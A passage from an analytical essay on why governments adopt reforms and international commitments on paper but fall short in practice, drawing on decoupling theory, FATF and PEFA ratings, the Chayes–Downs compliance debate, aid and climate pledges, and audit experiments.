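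Knowing who runs a programme also does little to predict how it will turn out. According to Vivalt's slides, predictions based on existing studies of whether a similar programme's effect would be positive or negative would typically be right 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*, a summary of an earlier version of the work, Vivalt reported that the median study differed from the average for its type of programme and outcome by a little less than 50%. With so much variation, many government programmes will do better than many NGO ones.

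Bold and colleagues describe the Kenyan government's national campaign to treat children for parasitic worms, inspired by a well-known experiment, as a successful expansion. They give no figures for it, and reaching many children doesn't by itself show that their health or schooling improved. Deworming is also very different from managing contract teachers, because a tablet works the same way whoever hands it out and treating children doesn't threaten anyone's job or salary. Bold and colleagues similarly expect governments to have less trouble with textbooks and school buildings than with programmes that depend on what staff believe about their future.

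Even programmes that affect teachers' jobs can work. Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman found that contract teachers raised scores by about 0.15 standard deviations in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, in schools that could use them as they liked. Bold and colleagues consider those conditions closer to the ministry's part of their experiment than to the NGO's. Chile's government carried out an ambitious education reform in cooperation with the teachers' union during the 1990s and 2000s. Governments can therefore sometimes overcome staff opposition by negotiating, especially if they start before the union has gone to court.

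### What this says about international commitments

Neither experiment involved an international commitment. In Udaipur a local NGO brought a scheme to a district government, and in Kenya a ministry adopted an idea that had worked in NGO trials, whereas a treaty or pledge passes from diplomats to an agency. The experiments compared results under different managers. They didn't measure how far a government fell short of its promises to other governments, so the 0.16 from Kenya is not an estimate of how much a treaty weakens when a national agency carries it out.

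The experiments help explain the last steps in carrying out an international commitment, which are the same as for any other policy. Even after a regulator has accepted the pesticide pledge, enforcing it also depends on supervisors who may not want to punish their staff. If Udaipur's health officials would not enforce an order from the head of their own district, they probably would not have been more willing to enforce an international agreement. They might have been, though, if the agreement had brought foreign money or outside reviewers.

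How well the findings transfer also depends on the job. Nurses and teachers work alone or in small groups across a large area, and supervisors seldom see them. A pesticide laboratory with ten chemists in one building is much easier to supervise. The union mattered in Kenya because the programme would have created thousands of low-paid jobs alongside better-paid ones. A pledge to test pesticides threatens importers more than it threatens the regulator's staff, so companies would be the ones putting pressure on supervisors, and might do so by requesting exemptions.

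A direct test would randomly vary, across districts, who supervises a duty the country has accepted internationally, or whether penalties are automatic. Neither experiment did this. Without such a test, an evaluator of the pesticide pledge could still borrow a method from Udaipur and count excuses as well as failures. Inspectors might record that a shop was closed or that they were needed elsewhere, and each entry could be true. But in Udaipur, the second nurses' recorded absences did not rise even as their actual presence on monitored days fell from over 60% to about 30%. Only the unannounced visits and the growing number of excuses revealed the decline.

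## How governments adopt the form of a reform without its function

Udaipur's monitoring scheme remained officially in place while the nurses' attendance collapsed. An evaluator who asked only whether the district monitored its nurses would have recorded a success. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for cases where an organisation keeps a formal policy but its daily practice goes on separately. A government can do this with a whole reform, whether for pesticides or AI. It passes a law, opens an agency and publishes a strategy, while officials go on working much as before.

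### Why organisations keep policies they don't follow

The classic account is Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Most theories at the time treated departments, job titles and written procedures as tools for coordinating complicated work. Meyer and Rowan proposed that organisations also adopt some structures because they are so widely accepted that going without them looks negligent or old-fashioned. Adopting them brings money and support, whether or not they help with the work.

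These accepted structures are general, so they often fit a particular job badly. For instance, a government curriculum may not suit a school's pupils. A school that enforces it strictly will teach them poorly, but one that openly rejects it risks losing its support. Decoupling lets the school avoid this choice by keeping the curriculum on paper, letting teachers do what works, and not looking too closely at the results. According to Meyer and Rowan, outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees tend to cooperate by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value, partly because an inspection implies doubt about the staff's competence or good faith.

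Meyer and Rowan offered propositions for other researchers to test, with examples but no data of their own. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall, since committed staff may work hard behind the scenes to keep them running. Such organisations may do some good while departing from official policy, like the regulator that prioritised counterfeits over new products.

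### How copied forms can keep an agency weak

In *Looking Like a State* (2012), Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews applied this idea to governments that receive foreign aid. They use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for copying the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere without gaining the ability to do what those institutions do. The same three later used the returned-letter experiment in *Building State Capability*.

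Suppose a donor wants to help a poor country keep the pesticide pledge. The donor can see within a year whether the country has passed a law and opened an agency, but it may take ten years to learn whether fewer farm workers are being poisoned. The donor therefore pays for the law and the agency and reports them as results. The agriculture ministry responds sensibly by copying the law of a country with a respected regulator. An official who spent the year teaching inspectors to spot forged certificates would have no new law or agency to show the donor.

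The copied law requires a full risk assessment of all 400 products on the market, but the new agency has only enough chemists for 50 a year. It can let an eight-year backlog build up, or it can approve files that nobody has read. Pritchett and colleagues use the term premature load bearing for cases where a government or its donors demand more of a young organisation than it can do. The damage can outlast the backlog, because staff learn that the rules are for show, importers who obeyed them feel foolish, and the politicians who backed the agency lose interest. The next minister can then announce a better law and a new agency, again with donor funding.

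Other reasonable responses to failure can also keep the cycle going. Training the chemists won't help much if the law still requires eight times as much work as they can do. A donor can set up a separate unit, with its own staff and salaries, that assesses pesticides well, but the government may not be able to afford to run the whole service that way.

Pritchett and colleagues call the result a capability trap, in which a state hardly improves despite decades of reform. To estimate the pace of progress, they assumed that each country had no capability at independence and divided its gain since then by the number of years. On a scale from 1 (Somalia) to 10 (Singapore), Myanmar scored 2.5 after 60 years, a gain of 0.025 points a year. At that pace it would need another 300 years to reach Singapore's level. The average across three such indicators for the 15 weakest countries is 672 years.

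A small error in a low score changes these figures greatly. If Myanmar's true score were 1.75, the wait would be 660 years. Projecting past progress in a straight line also assumes that a country won't speed up. The calculation is good evidence that many states have improved slowly since independence, but it doesn't show that copied institutions are the reason.

In the Solomon Islands, foreign donors paid for a modern courthouse and jail after the violence of the early 2000s. Officials used the courthouse only twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing because magistrates seldom visited. In India, a 1996 survey of rural schools in several states found that 48% of teachers were absent. The government launched a national programme in 2001 that paid for buildings, training and more teachers. When researchers returned in 2008, they found higher enrolment and better buildings,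 but their preliminary results showed that 48% of teachers were still absent.

India's programme did more than the teacher absence rate suggests. It hired teachers, so more of them could be in class even if the rate stayed the same. Enrolment also rose. But nationwide tests found no systematic improvement in basic reading and arithmetic, the skills the schools were meant to teach.

### Budget reform in 31 African governments

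Case studies can't show how common the problem is. Andrews (2010), in *How Far Have Public Financial Management Reforms Come in Africa?*, looked for it in a larger dataset. Donors and governments assess how a country manages public money using a common framework called PEFA, which grades 73 features, or dimensions, from A to D. Andrews converted the grades to numbers (A is 4, D is 1), set aside nine dimensions that concern budget outcomes or donors, and compared the other 64 across 31 African governments.

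The 64 dimensions cover the budget process from planning to audit. They include whether the government has a budget calendar, how it collects taxes and controls its payroll, whether it reconciles its bank accounts, and whether the legislature reads the auditor's reports. Andrews found three gaps.

| Comparison | Average scores | Difference | Countries scoring D on a typical dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
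| Preparing budgets / executing and checking them | – | just under 0.25 | 6.9 / 11 |
| Laws and processes / practice | 2.33 / 1.91 | 0.42 | 6.6 / 13.5 |
| Few central actors / many dispersed ones | 2.42 / 1.97 | 0.45 | 5.8 / 12.9 |

(For the first comparison, Andrews reports only the difference.)

Legislatures illustrate the first gap. They averaged 2.37 for their part in preparing the budget but 1.68 for examining audit reports afterwards. For the third gap, Andrews compares two kinds of bookkeeping. Governments averaged 2.55 for regularly reconciling bank accounts, which the treasury can do by itself, but 1.71 for clearing advances and suspense accounts, which many ministries hold.

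The third gap also affected where money went. Governments averaged 2.8 for keeping total spending close to the budget, but only 1.8 for spending the money on what they had budgeted for. A government that budgets 100 for clinics and 100 for roads, then spends 40 and 160, still matches its total budget. A pesticide laboratory could appear in the budget every year and never receive its money.

The three gaps overlap a great deal. If they didn't, the strongest kind of dimension (preparing budgets, on paper, in a central office) would score about 1.1 points higher than the weakest (carrying them out, in practice, across many ministries), but the actual difference is only a little over 0.6. Central offices do much of the document writing, so it's hard to tell whether a task went badly because it went beyond paperwork or because it involved many people.

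The gap between law and practice, which matters most for isomorphic mimicry, is also partly a result of how Andrews defined it. Three people independently sorted the dimensions, and put a dimension under "law" if a government could get a C on it with little practical action. Scores on these dimensions will be higher because they were chosen for having a C that is easier to get. For example, a government can get a C for a rudimentary budget calendar even if ministries miss its dates by months, but to get a C for multi-year planning it has to produce real forecasts every year.

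The written reports that accompany the scores are better evidence. In about 15% of cases, they explicitly mention poor implementation. A closer reading of six reports found less explicit references too, which suggests a rate of about 22%, or 14 of the 64 dimensions in a typical country. Governments therefore commonly had procedures they didn't follow in practice, though assessors didn't describe this in most cases. The average score for laws and processes was 2.33, barely above a C, so many of these governments fell short on form as well as function.

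A high score shows that a country resembles what the framework's designers considered good practice, which may not be what the country needs. Norway said that some of the practices that earned it Cs and Ds, in areas such as internal audit and medium-term budgeting, suited its circumstances. According to Pritchett and colleagues, Mozambique ranked behind only South Africa and Mauritius in Africa, averaging a B for laws and a C for practice. But officials in its ministries complained that the new system demanded management skills they didn't have, and that nobody had asked them what they needed.

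### Rules and results against money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989, rates form and function separately. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* counts 205 jurisdictions that have committed at the highest political level to its 40 recommendations for stopping criminals and terrorists from moving money. Experts from other governments evaluate each jurisdiction.

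The first scale, technical compliance, measures whether a country has the required laws, regulations and powers. Each recommendation gets one of four grades: compliant (no shortcomings), largely compliant (minor ones), partially compliant (moderate ones) or non-compliant (major ones). The second scale, effectiveness, measures how well the country achieves 11 goals, such as supervisors making banks follow the rules and courts convicting launderers. Each goal is graded high, substantial, moderate or low. "Substantial" means the country largely achieves the goal and needs moderate improvements. "Moderate" means it achieves the goal to some extent and needs major improvements.

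FATF (2022) gives the latest totals for both scales, based on 120 jurisdictions evaluated by the end of 2021. The top two grades on each scale count as satisfactory.

| Group | Satisfactory on rules | Satisfactory on effectiveness | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FATF members | 85% | 43% | 42 points |
| Members of its regional bodies only | 73% | 14% | 59 points |
| All 120 | 76% | 21% | 55 points |

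FATF's summary describes the 76% as a share of countries, but the chart behind it shows averages of ratings. The gap between rules and practice is easier to interpret for company ownership. Criminals often hide money in companies whose real owners are secret. Although 52% of jurisdictions had adequate rules on disclosing owners, only 9% applied them effectively.

The 55-point gap partly reflects when FATF graded rules and effectiveness. When a country fixes a law after its evaluation, FATF can raise its grade for rules, but the effectiveness grades in these totals all come from the original evaluation. In a ratings table from FATF (2025), Albania's grade for sanctions against terrorist financing rose from partially compliant to compliant between 2018 and 2023, and several of its other grades for rules improved. All 11 of its effectiveness grades stayed the same, but because they date from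 the original evaluation, they don't show whether Albania's performance changed.

Follow-up raised the satisfactory share for the recommendation on assessing risks from 51% to 75%. If the other recommendations rose as much, which is only a guess, about 52% of rules were satisfactory at the time of the evaluations. The gap would then be 31 points, which is much smaller but still large.

The two scales also aren't equally demanding. A country can fail on effectiveness while achieving every goal "to some extent", so the 21% doesn't mean the other 79% of rules do nothing. A good effectiveness grade doesn't prove that there is less money laundering, because many of the goals concern outputs, such as investigations and prosecutions, and nobody has a reliable count of the crime itself.

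More recent figures cover countries' rules more fully than their results. NGM's *About the FATF*, a summary of FATF's 2024–25 annual report, puts technical compliance above 75% in every major area but gives no matching figure for effectiveness. In Europe, eucrim, a journal on European criminal law, reports that jurisdictions under the regional body MONEYVAL had received 193 upgrades for their rules, but weaknesses remained in prosecuting launderers and confiscating their assets.

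Even a rule as simple as a ban needs enforcement. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) allows countries to ban businesses that trade cryptocurrencies and similar assets, and some have done so. In a 2026 update, FATF found that these countries still had trouble identifying and punishing the businesses that operated anyway.

### Form may have to come first

Most reforms need some form before they can work. An inspector can't fine a shop until a law sets rules for it, and a court can't convict anyone of money laundering until a law makes it a crime. If passing laws takes two years and developing competent investigators takes ten, a study in the fifth year will find plenty of form and little function even if the reform is going well.

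In a Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had completed their assessment of money-laundering risks within a year before the evaluators' visit. For more than half, it was their first. As FATF points out, these governments often hadn't had time to act on what they found, but the timing also suggests that many of them wrote the assessment because the evaluators were coming. FATF also complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach to adopting laws.

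Andrews's data offer some support for the optimistic view that countries acquire form first and function later. When he sorted the 31 countries into five groups by overall score, the bottom groups were weak on nearly everything. The middle group was improving its laws, budget preparation and central offices. The top group had those strengths and was also beginning to improve practice in dispersed agencies. Countries with a longer commitment to reform generally did better. But Andrews compared different countries at roughly one time, and those at the top also tended to have faster growth and more stable politics, so the middle group may never follow them. Andrews himself responds to the argument that countries just need more time by saying that time helps only if they use it well.

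Some countries have improved both their rules and the effectiveness of those rules. RegTech Analyst's *Malaysia clears key FATF hurdles in 2025 AML review* reports notable gains in Malaysia's ratings for both. One example doesn't show how many countries will succeed, but it does show that a copied standard can become effective in practice.

Pritchett and colleagues' distinctive claim is that rewards for form reduce the pressure to acquire function. They don't dispute that states need laws, and they accept that some things, such as a vaccine, are worth copying exactly. Neither Andrews's data nor FATF's totals test the claim about rewards. Both would look much the same if rewards had not reduced anyone's motivation and laws were simply easier to pass than to enforce. FATF's members, mostly large economies, scored only 12 points higher than other jurisdictions on rules but 29 points higher on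 effectiveness. Greater capacity would explain this pattern at least as well as less mimicry would.

FATF rewards function as well as form. It can put a country under review for having too many low effectiveness grades or for missing laws, and the review may end in a public warning to the world's banks. If 76% of rules but only 21% of results are satisfactory even under this pressure, rewarding function may be harder than critics of donors suppose.

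### "Mimicry" without an intent to deceive

None of the cases that Pritchett and colleagues describe shows a minister or official who planned a facade, although the word "mimicry" and their description of copied forms as "camouflage" that hides dysfunction both suggest pretence. The Mozambican officials seem to have received a system that didn't fit, and India's government did spend money on schools.

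The older sociological work doesn't assume an intent to deceive. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence and good faith in decoupled organisations is "in no way fraudulent". DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that organisations in the same field become alike because each is trying to deal rationally with uncertainty. A new regulator that doesn't know how to control pesticides could reasonably start by copying one that does. Pritchett and colleagues also say that donors promote mimicry "inadvertently", so their theory holds even if everyone involved is sincere.

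It's safer to use "mimicry" only to describe a copied form that lacks the function, and to require separate evidence for any claim about motives. Internal records could provide that evidence, for instance by showing that a ministry reported full compliance when it knew its agency had no inspectors. Motive also affects how a government responds to bad news. If a laboratory turns out not to be testing anything, a minister who sincerely wanted the reform has a reason to fix the problem, while one who wanted only the donor's money has a reason to keep it quiet.

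### Telling an early stage from a permanent facade

A single evaluation can't distinguish a reform that is still taking effect from one that exists only on paper, because both have good laws and poor practice. Comparing countries by the age of their laws can help. Suppose 40 countries adopted anti-money-laundering rules ten years ago and another 40 did so two years ago. If evaluators find that 16 of the early adopters and 4 of the later ones are effective, practice probably improves with time. If they find 8 in each group, the eight extra years seem to have made no difference. Following the same countries over time would be better still, because early adopters may have been better governed from the start.

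FATF's new round of evaluations should allow this, since it will give many countries a second set of effectiveness grades. The round has only just begun, with the first two of FATF's own evaluations published in December 2025 (FATF, 2026). The method has also changed since the previous round, so some apparent progress or decline will come from that change.

Budgets and staffing can give an earlier indication of whether an agency is becoming able to do its job. A laboratory that employs 3 chemists in its first year, 8 in its third and 15 in its fifth probably is, even if it still misses most of its targets. One that has had 3 chemists and no money for chemicals for five years probably isn't, especially if the ministry has meanwhile published two new strategies. Meyer and Rowan predicted that decoupled organisations would avoid evaluation, so an agency that publishes its own failure rate is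 also less likely to be a facade. Not publishing it is weaker evidence that an agency is a facade, because an honest agency may also fear losing its budget over bad figures.

The strongest test of a reform comes after the outside reward ends. If the reform was a facade, practice should decline once the donor leaves or the warning is lifted, even though the law remains. FATF already checks practice before it removes a country from its "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. In June 2026, it decided that Bulgaria had substantially completed its action plan, but still required a visit to verify that the reforms had begun and would continue. Governments have the most to gain from making a good impression at that point. A second, unannounced visit three years later would show whether investigators were still opening cases when the country's listing no longer depended on their doing so.

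## Unable or unwilling: two explanations and the remedies they imply

A government that stops prosecuting money launderers once it is off the grey list may never have wanted to prosecute them, or it may have lost the donor money that paid its investigators. Training more investigators does little if the government is unwilling to prosecute, and threatening to list the country again does little if it can't pay them. Scholars of international law and politics have argued since the early 1990s about which kind of failure is more common.

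### The case for help and patience

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that most governments that fall short of a treaty never decided to break it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Governments generally mean to keep their treaties. They don't have to sign one that harms them, and they often spend years negotiating terms they can live with. Afterwards officials follow the rule as a matter of routine, because reconsidering it all the time would waste scarce staff.
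2. When a government does fall short, the usual causes are an ambiguous text, a lack of money, staff or expertise, or the time that social and economic changes take.
3. Military and economic sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, so governments rarely use them.
4. Treaty members should therefore settle disputes about meaning, help governments that lack capacity, and allow time. They should also put up with some non-compliance, much as American police put up with drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit.

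The part about capacity is the most convincing. Any state can keep a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, because it only has to refrain from testing. A treaty that requires a 30% cut in sulphur dioxide emissions is much harder to keep, because the government has to change what power stations and drivers do. Even reporting can be beyond a state's capacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of the members had fully reported their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the data without help.

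The first step is weaker, as Chayes and Chayes admit. They say that nobody can measure how often states comply in general. For example, there is no clear way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They adopt the assumption because it is useful for improving treaties, which doesn't make it evidence that deliberate violations are rare. They cite a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two centuries of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which a commitment was inconvenient enough to raise a serious question about keeping it. This could mean that the United States is law-abiding, or that it seldom makes commitments that are inconvenient to keep.

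One of Chayes and Chayes's own cases also suggests unwillingness rather than inability. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although its missile defence treaty with the United States allowed such radars only on the edge of its territory. Chayes and Chayes use the case to show that a treaty can survive a serious breach. But the Soviet government could tell that the site was far from the border, and it agreed to remove the radar only after the United States had spent years tying the issue to progress on future arms agreements.

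### The reply: governments choose promises they can keep

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance is usually high and enforcement rare, but denied that this makes enforcement unnecessary. In their analogy, a school board member wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district, where orchestras have cut rehearsals by 75%, and in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier music.

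Governments choose which treaties to sign. If they mostly sign shallow ones, which require little beyond what they would have done anyway, a high compliance rate is weak evidence of how they would treat deep ones.

Suppose governments could sign 100 agreements, 60 shallow and 40 deep. Without enforcement, they would keep 95% of the shallow ones and 30% of the deep ones. They can roughly foresee this, so they sign all the shallow agreements and only ten deep ones.

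| | Shallow | Deep | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible agreements | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Signed | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Kept | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Kept, as a share of those signed | 95% | 30% | 86% |

Compliance with the signed agreements is 86% with no enforcement at all, but governments would keep only about nine of the other 30 deep agreements, or fewer if negotiators had already picked the easiest ones. A researcher who studies the signed agreements might therefore overestimate how well governments would keep the rest.

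The compliance rate is also a poor guide to what agreements achieve. If each shallow agreement that governments keep reduces pollution by 1 unit, and each deep one by 10, the signed agreements reduce it by 87 units (57 from shallow agreements and 30 from deep ones). If governments signed the other 30 deep agreements too, compliance would fall to 69%, but the total reduction would rise to 177 units. An agreement can fail even with perfect compliance. Chayes and Chayes mention that whaling nations stayed within their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high.

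Downs and colleagues also explain why deep agreements should need more enforcement. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them. Both gain, but each would gain more for a while by raising its own tariff again. If one cheats, the other abandons the agreement for n periods. In simplified form, cheating doesn't pay as long as

one-time gain from cheating ≤ b × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

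where b is what the agreement is worth to a country in each period, and 0.95 reflects an interest rate of 5%. Two periods of punishment cost the cheat 1.85b, which is enough to protect a 5% cut in tariffs. Permanent punishment costs 19b, and even that can't protect a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. The 37% depends on invented preferences, so only the direction of the result matters. It also disappears where nobody gains by cheating, as when countries agree on a common radio frequency for ships in distress. Downs and colleagues admit that nobody can easily tell how many treaties are of each kind.

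Their historical evidence is mixed but useful. An American–Soviet arms agreement of 1979, SALT II, let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50–70%, close to what both sides had planned. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as they made deeper commitments. Under the old rules a country that lost a dispute could block the verdict, whereas the World Trade Organization authorises retaliation unless its members unanimously refuse. Two navies also deliberately broke a 1920s treaty limiting the size of warships, though they understood its text and had the skill to build smaller ships. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, and two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000.

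Downs and colleagues chose these cases as counterexamples, so they don't show how common deliberate violation is. Some treaties also seem to contradict their own view. Treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s removed a whole class of missiles from Europe and cut strategic warheads by 40% without provisions for enforcement. They reply that these treaties may be shallower than they look, because the political system that would have built the weapons no longer existed. That reply doesn't fit the missile treaty well, because the Soviet Union signed it four years before it dissolved. And if researchers call an agreement shallow whenever governments keep it voluntarily, nothing can count against the theory. They need to estimate depth before they look at compliance.

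### A test on rich donors: the Paris Declaration

Foreign aid is a fairly clean test of the two explanations, because rich donors have plenty of money and officials. In the Paris Declaration of 2005, donors and developing countries agreed on 13 measurable targets for 2010 about how they would give and manage aid. Donors were to send more of their missions jointly, route more aid through recipients' financial systems, and stop requiring recipients to spend it with companies from the donor country. Recipients were to improve their development strategies and financial management. The targets had numbers and a date, so vague wording explains little of any failure to meet them. There was no penalty for missing them.

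Donors met one of the 13 targets, "by the narrowest of margins", according to Koenders and Abdel-Malek (2011) in *Are We Ready to Meet Today's Development Challenges?*. That target, probably one of the shallowest, was to coordinate their support for building capacity, which the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, described as a commitment to talk more to each other. Koenders and Abdel-Malek chaired the working party that oversaw the monitoring. In their foreword to *Aid Effectiveness 2005–10* (2011), the full results published by the OECD, the rich countries' policy organisation, they called many of the remaining obstacles "ultimately political – rather than technical".

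Donors aimed to carry out 40% of their missions jointly and managed 19%, a failure that had little to do with ability. Two aid agencies that want to visit the same ministry in the same week need only contact each other and be willing to share the credit. The explanation is less clear for aid through recipients' financial systems, because a donor may reasonably fear that a weak system will lose the money. But donors didn't systematically make more use of these systems where the systems had become more reliable, which counts against that explanation.

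If capacity were the main constraint, donors should have done better than the countries they were helping. OECD (2011) reports that they seem to have done worse, although results varied a lot among both donors and recipients. Donors lose little by ignoring a recipient's wishes, while a recipient that ignores its donors' wishes may lose aid. At least one donor showed that the targets were achievable. *Development Co-operation Report 2010* (OECD, 2010) reports that the United Kingdom had already met seven of the ten targets that applied to it.

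Donors broke a simpler promise in the same years. G8 members and other donors had pledged to increase aid by 2010 and missed the target by at least $19 billion. Devex, a development news site, reports that only a little over $1 billion of this shortfall came from the economic crisis shrinking donors' incomes. Africa received $11 billion of the extra $25 billion that G8 members had promised it. Some parliaments faced angry voters and rising deficits in 2009, but a finance ministry that chooses to spend elsewhere isn't unable to pay in the sense Chayes and Chayes had in mind.

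The score of one out of 13 is harsh, since a near miss counts the same as no progress, and the OECD thought most of the targets were still within reach. Five years is also a short time for a country to rebuild its financial management, though the short deadline is less of an excuse for donors that had to change only their own procedures. On balance, the Paris Declaration supports Downs and colleagues, but it had no enforcement, so it can't show that penalties would have worked.

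### Climate pledges: policies never adopted and policies that underperform

Climate pledges make it possible to see where governments fall short. *Taking stock of the implementation gap in climate policy* (Fransen, Meckling and colleagues, 2023) divides the gap between pledged and actual emissions into two parts. Suppose a country pledges to cut its annual emissions to 80 million tonnes by 2030. Analysts project 90 million under the policies it has adopted, but actual emissions are 97 million. The policy adoption gap is the 10 million tonnes between the pledge and the projection, which the government adopted no policies to cut. The policy outcome gap is the remaining 7 million, because the adopted policies did less than the projections assumed. If solar panels had become unexpectedly cheap and emissions had fallen to 85 million, the outcome gap would have been minus 5 million.

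The adoption gap for the first round of pledges under the 2015 Paris Agreement ranged from −84% to 85% of a country's 2019 emissions. A negative gap means that existing policies already did more than the pledge required. Countries with negative gaps were more likely to have pledges that outside analysts rated "critically insufficient", as the selection argument predicts. Norway had one of the largest positive gaps, and it doesn't lack money or competent officials.

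A large adoption gap can arise even when a leader means to keep a pledge. In 2009 President Barack Obama offered an American emissions target based on what a bill then before Congress could deliver. The bill died after opposition from the coal lobby and others, and because Senate rules let senators block votes. Jair Bolsonaro, by contrast, was dismantling Brazil's forest protection when he pledged that the country would reach net-zero emissions. Obama was willing and Congress wasn't, so the question of whether "the United States" was willing has no single answer.

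The outcome gap is better known from cases where agencies are weak. Fransen and colleagues attribute part of South Africa's trouble with its carbon tax to limited state capacity, combined with opposition from interest groups. In richer countries, they argue, agencies usually have the staff they need but may be too close to the polluters. Because they couldn't measure the outcome gap directly, they compared experts' scores for countries' policies with later results on emissions and energy. Many countries had strong policies and weak results, or the reverse. Both sets of scores come from the same index, and results also depend on factors such as a country's rivers and industries, so the comparison can only suggest where an outcome gap might exist. Neither gap followed the usual division between rich and poor countries.

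The latest UN figures show how an adoption gap can shrink without any government doing more. Each autumn the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates how much the world will warm by 2100 if governments fully carry out their pledges, and how much if they only continue current policies. The 2025 figures come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025), and the 2026 figures from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

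| Edition | Pledges kept in full | Current policies | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C | 0.3–0.5°C |
| October 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C | 0.2°C |

The difference has narrowed largely because the United States left the Paris Agreement, so UNEP replaced the American pledge in its calculation with current American policies. Mail & Guardian reports that governments had otherwise made little overall progress in aligning their policies with their pledges. The Straits Times' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action, UN chief warns* cites a co-author of the UN report, who said that upward revisions of past emissions had also worsened the outlook.

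Shallow pledges can hide other countries' failures too. According to GreenTech Lead's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, the G20 countries together were on course to miss their 2030 targets by 2 billion tonnes a year, or by up to 4 billion if some members' easy overachievement was not used to offset the others' shortfall. Türkiye could hardly miss its 2035 target of 643 million tonnes. *BM 2026 İklim Raporu*, an account of the 2026 edition in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reports that the country can reach it without any new policy.

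For emissions, the size of the pledged cuts matters more than whether governments deliver them. The UN's most ambitious remaining path requires global emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that full delivery of every current pledge would cut them by 11–15%, only a quarter to a third of what that path needs.

### Paying for commitments

If governments fail because they are short of money, funding their commitments should help. The Open Government Partnership, a voluntary scheme in which governments write two-year plans to become more transparent, has unusually good records on this, because independent reviewers grade every commitment. Falla (2017), in *Why OGP Commitments Fall Behind*, found that governments completed only about a third by the end of a plan. Among commitments that governments had withdrawn or not started by the halfway point,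 reviewers blamed a lack of money or technical skill in about one case in three. Vague or dependent wording and poor coordination were each about as common, and a lack of political support or a change of government affected about a quarter. (One commitment could have several problems, and for 105 of them there wasn't enough information to name any.)

Falla then compared 39 national plans. Those with a dedicated budget scored 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale of completion, though the margin of error puts the difference anywhere from just under 0.1 to a little over 0.5. Budgets explained about 14% of the variation in completion between plans. Completion had no significant link with a change in the head of state, a permanent forum with citizens' groups or the direct involvement of the president's or prime minister's office, although 39 plans are too few to rule out moderate effects.

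Money probably didn't cause even this modest difference. A ministry that intends to do something usually budgets for it, so funding may be a sign of willingness. Falla also warns that officials may blame a lack of funds when the real problem is a lack of political support. Estonia had substantially or fully carried out 19 of 23 commitments by the halfway point, and most of them had funding. But most were also activities the government had already planned under other strategies, which makes them shallow. Serbia made similar progress on eight of its 13 commitments with little or no funding. Its prime minister had prioritized fighting corruption and joining the European Union, and the EU expected results.

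The scheme also offers a rough test of whether clearer wording helps. Staff trained officials to write more specific commitments, and wording problems became much less common among the commitments that failed. The share with substantial or full progress by the halfway point rose from 50% to 56%, but the share completed fell from 26% to 21%. Clearer drafting may have done more to reveal failures than to prevent them. However, early plans varied in length, so the rounds aren't fully comparable.

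Financial aid for compliance has its best record under the Montreal Protocol. Chayes and Chayes describe it as the first treaty whose members agreed to pay a significant part of developing countries' extra costs of complying. Since 1991 its Multilateral Fund, which richer countries finance, has paid for work such as converting refrigerator factories to other chemicals. Nearly all developing countries ended ordinary CFC use by their 2010 deadline.

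Downs and colleagues cited the same treaty as an example of a shallow commitment, because most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before governments had ratified it. They may be right about rich countries in the 1980s. But the 1987 text called for a 50% cut, and in 1990 the members agreed to a complete phase-out. That was probably a large change from what a poor country with growing demand for refrigerators would otherwise have done. In terms of their model, the Fund reduced the temptation to cheat without changing the depth of the commitment. The Fund's share of the success is uncertain, since substitutes also became cheaper and the treaty restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that had not joined.

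Funding didn't remove the need for checks either. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, although China had received money from the Fund to close its CFC factories. Emissions fell again after the findings became public and the Chinese authorities tightened enforcement. The government may have been willing all along but unaware of the illegal producers; either way, measurements by people outside the country revealed the problem.

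### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Measurement helps only if the people who do it have no reason to lie. In the Indian state of Gujarat, some plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. An auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, in about 470 of these plants. In a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common pool, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

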